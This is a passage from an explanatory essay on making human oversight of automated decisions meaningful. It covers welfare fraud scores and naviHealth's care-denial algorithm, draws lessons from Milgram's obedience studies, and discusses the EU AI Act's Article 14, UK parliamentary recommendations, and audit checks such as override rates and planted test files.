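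The officer should therefore know in advance that he may have to explain any file, whether he stopped the payments or continued them. The person who hears the explanation should work outside the fraud team and have no savings target. If the officer explains himself only to the manager who set the threshold, he will probably learn to give reasons for suspending people.

### Refusing without a confrontation

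In Milgram's experiments, far fewer people continued to the highest shock when the experimenter left the room. A button that sends a doubtful file to another team, and keeps the payments running in the meantime, could similarly let the officer refuse without calling his manager. Participants in the studies of AI supervisors also seemed less worried about being judged by a machine than by a manager, so he might find it easy to disagree with the score if no manager was involved.

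But a quiet refusal may help only one person. When the experimenter was out of the room, some of Milgram's participants secretly gave weak shocks and assured him that they were following the procedure. This spared the learner, but the experimenter never found out that they objected. An officer who quietly diverts every file like the cleaner's leaves his colleagues to deal with the same fault. The department could publish the number of diverted files, grouped by reason and without officers' names, and make someone responsible for investigating clusters.

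People are more likely to refuse when they see others dissent. Milgram's participants rarely went on to the highest shock after others in the teacher role had refused, or when two experimenters disagreed in front of them. A department can encourage the same behaviour by letting officers see that colleagues override the AI system, and by ruling that an override made in good faith can't count against anyone.

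Dissent at naviHealth took a less effective form than in Milgram's experiment, where the rebels stopped giving shocks in front of the person who had to decide what to do next. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth employees complained to one another in 2021 that the company was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor said that one doctor who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading" everything they wrote, and told the employees to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager later said the company didn't know about these complaints, and they apparently didn't reach anyone who would act on them.

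Keating suggests that people who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly treated a computer's warning of an American missile launch as false. Petrov said his superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook. An organisation that responds this way to a good refusal shouldn't count on other staff to refuse when they should.

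### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose each of two officers notices 60% of harmful suspensions, and payments stop only if both approve. If they judge independently, both miss 16% of the harmful ones (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one officer alone. But if each checks less carefully because the other is there, and notices only 40%, they both miss 36%. The department would then have doubled its staff costs to reduce missed harmful suspensions from 40% to 36%. It would also miss more fraud, since either officer could block a justified suspension.

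In another simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Two people looking at the same output can make the same mistake, and sharing the task may make both feel less responsible, as it did for the supervisors in Bandura's punishment experiment.

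The second officer should therefore see the payslips but neither the score nor his colleague's decision. Even that protects the cleaner only if the officer does the work himself. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI fired several contractors hired to grade its models' answers for having AI do the grading.

### Contact and loyalty

Milgram's participants obeyed less when the learner was close, which suggests that officers should meet some of the people whose payments they stop. But naviHealth's coordinators talked to patients and their families, in person or by telephone, and this seems to have made some coordinators miserable without making them able to refuse. Similarly, drone crews were distressed by seeing their victims but still fired. Having the head of department meet claimants might do more good, because the head can change the target.

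The last measure is to define the organisation's mission so that refusing to do harm counts as loyalty. If people do harm because they believe in a cause, as engaged followership holds, the way the organisation describes that cause matters a good deal. One naviHealth document listed the 1% target under the goal to "ensure appropriate utilization". An executive said that people would generally rather be at home, and a former coordinator supported the tool for that reason. Many patients do want to go home, but a worthy purpose can make it harder to notice a patient who isn't ready to leave.

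The benefits department could define its purpose as paying the right people the right amount, and give officers as much credit for preventing a wrongful suspension as for catching a fraud. It would need to check that each suspension would have been wrongful, or officers would get easy credit for refusing sound recommendations.

| Measure | Explanation it relies on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining decisions to a named person | People check more when they expect to justify themselves | Tested with cockpit automation: it helped students but not pilots |
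| Refusing without a confrontation | People obey to avoid a scene | Extrapolated from Milgram |
| A second reviewer | Independent people make different mistakes | Tested with cockpit automation: pairs did no better |
| Protected dissent and colleagues who refuse | Refusal looks possible once others do it | Extrapolated from Milgram |
| Contact with the people affected | Harm is harder to ignore at close range | Extrapolated from Milgram; naviHealth suggests it isn't enough |
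| A mission that rewards refusing harm | People do harm for causes they believe in | Extrapolated from a disputed theory |

The cockpit systems in these tests were simple compared with current AI, so even the tested measures might work differently for an officer using a fraud score or a persuasive chatbot.

### What the law asks for

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest rules short of a ban to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw essential benefits, so the officer's fraud score would probably count as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their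 faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply to systems like the officer's from August 2026, but according to McClune, changes made in 2026 give most global companies until December 2027 to comply.

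Article 14 mentions automation bias but not moral disengagement. The training it encourages can help with the bias. In the crew study, teaching people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, though not how often they missed problems the system hadn't flagged. But an officer could understand automation bias, recognise that the score is wrong and still press "suspend" because he doesn't think the decision is his.

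The law also lets people override a system without clearly protecting them when they do. McClune complains that "the systems penalize exactly that person". A department might argue that its screen complies with Article 14 even if its officers are afraid to use the override button. A regulator could reply that an officer who risks his job by disagreeing has neither authority nor support. That reading of "authority" and "support" seems right, but the law doesn't mention performance targets, so a court may have to settle the question.

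In Britain, Parliament's human rights committee has asked for stronger rules. In its September report, quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick's addition matters most for the naviHealth coordinators, who often had their own view.

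The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also recommends an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong people

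*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The policies assume that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that they can't. The promise of oversight reassures the public about a system that the government might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. The operator also becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone the agency and its supplier can blame when the system does harm.

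The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but can't end care on "that prediction alone". If "alone" is read loosely, an insurer could make a denial legitimate by having a doctor sign it, however briefly he looked at the file. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth raises a similar problem, because the company promised that people would decide, and someone has to say how much thought counts as deciding. The court has at least treated staff incentives as relevant by ordering the company to disclose how it paid and disciplined its staff.

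Green accepts human oversight, but he wants agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before they adopt it. This puts the burden on the agency instead of the officer. This requirement would have helped expose a fraud system whose officers had 20 seconds per file. But the agency would usually produce the evidence itself, and might do so with its most careful officers in a quiet week.

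The law could also make the organisation that uses the system liable for the harm. The organisation sets the targets and the workload, so it can do more than the officer to prevent mistakes, and it has less reason to impose a 1% limit on overrides if it must pay for wrongful suspensions. However, the British committee criticises technology companies for passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and less ability to identify the risks. A small council can't inspect a model that its supplier keeps secret. It makes more sense to divide liability by what each party could have prevented. The supplier would be liable for faults in the score, and the council for a target that stops officers from correcting them.

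A government can also forbid the use, which is the best answer when no affordable form of oversight catches enough serious mistakes. But a broad ban can prevent useful applications too. Former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm helped them understand patients' needs, and that the problem was how managers applied it. A narrower rule could let coordinators use the prediction to order a wheelchair or arrange help at home, but bar managers from using it as a target.

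Crick also cites Crootof and colleagues (2023), who point out that organisations put people into automated systems for different purposes, such as correcting errors, slowing a process down, taking responsibility or dealing with the public. Lynch was trying to correct errors, but to the families she was mostly the person who brought the bad news. A law that requires only "a human" lets the organisation claim credit for every purpose while giving that person the time and power to fulfil only one.

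### Checking whether anyone is really overseeing the system

If a department has to prove that its oversight works, the easiest evidence to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject. A rate of zero over thousands of files is a bad sign unless the system is nearly perfect. But a higher rate is weak evidence that officers are catching harmful recommendations. Suppose an officer reviews 200 recommendations a day, ten of which are for harmful suspensions. An officer who made no mistakes would override those ten, a rate of 5%. An officer who overrode ten files at random would have the same rate but would stop, on average, only one harmful suspension every two days. If the department sets a minimum rate, officers can meet it by overriding trivial cases. The department should also count how many overrides stand, since managers may quietly reverse them.

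Review times are better evidence of bad oversight than of good oversight. Nobody can read a set of payslips in one second. Potter reports that a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that software let its doctors deny claims in batches at about that speed. A log confirming this would be enough to show that oversight was bad. A log of five minutes per file would show only that the file was open for that long. The officer could have been doing something else, or the department could have disabled the button until a timer ran out.

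The most direct test is to slip wrong recommendations into the queue and see whether officers reject them. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The department knows the right answer for each planted file, so it can measure how many of the mistakes officers catch. It would have to make sure that no planted suspension reaches a real family.

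An officer who catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes scores 90%, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A department can also inflate its score by planting obvious mistakes or warning its staff. Even without a warning, officers may learn to recognise the fakes, for example because invented claimants have tidier records.

Planted files are also a better test of whether an officer notices a bad recommendation than of whether he would refuse to follow it. An officer who suspects a test knows that rejecting the recommendation is the safe answer, whereas on an ordinary file it could count against him. To test the organisation as well as the officer, an outside auditor could plant files without telling the managers and follow what happens after each refusal. The department would fail if a manager ordered an officer to stop payments that the officer had rightly kept running.

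| Check | What it can reveal | How an organisation or operator can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Officers who never disagree | Overriding trivial cases, or reversing overrides later |
| Review time | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file | Leaving files open, or adding a timer |
| Planted wrong recommendations | How many mistakes officers catch | Planting easy mistakes, warning staff, or learning to spot the fakes |

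An auditor can learn more by comparing these records over time. Suppose the number of overrides halves in the month after managers tighten a target, although the system and the mix of claims stay the same. If officers still catch as many planted mistakes as before, they can evidently still recognise a bad recommendation, so the auditor should ask what now happens to officers who refuse one.
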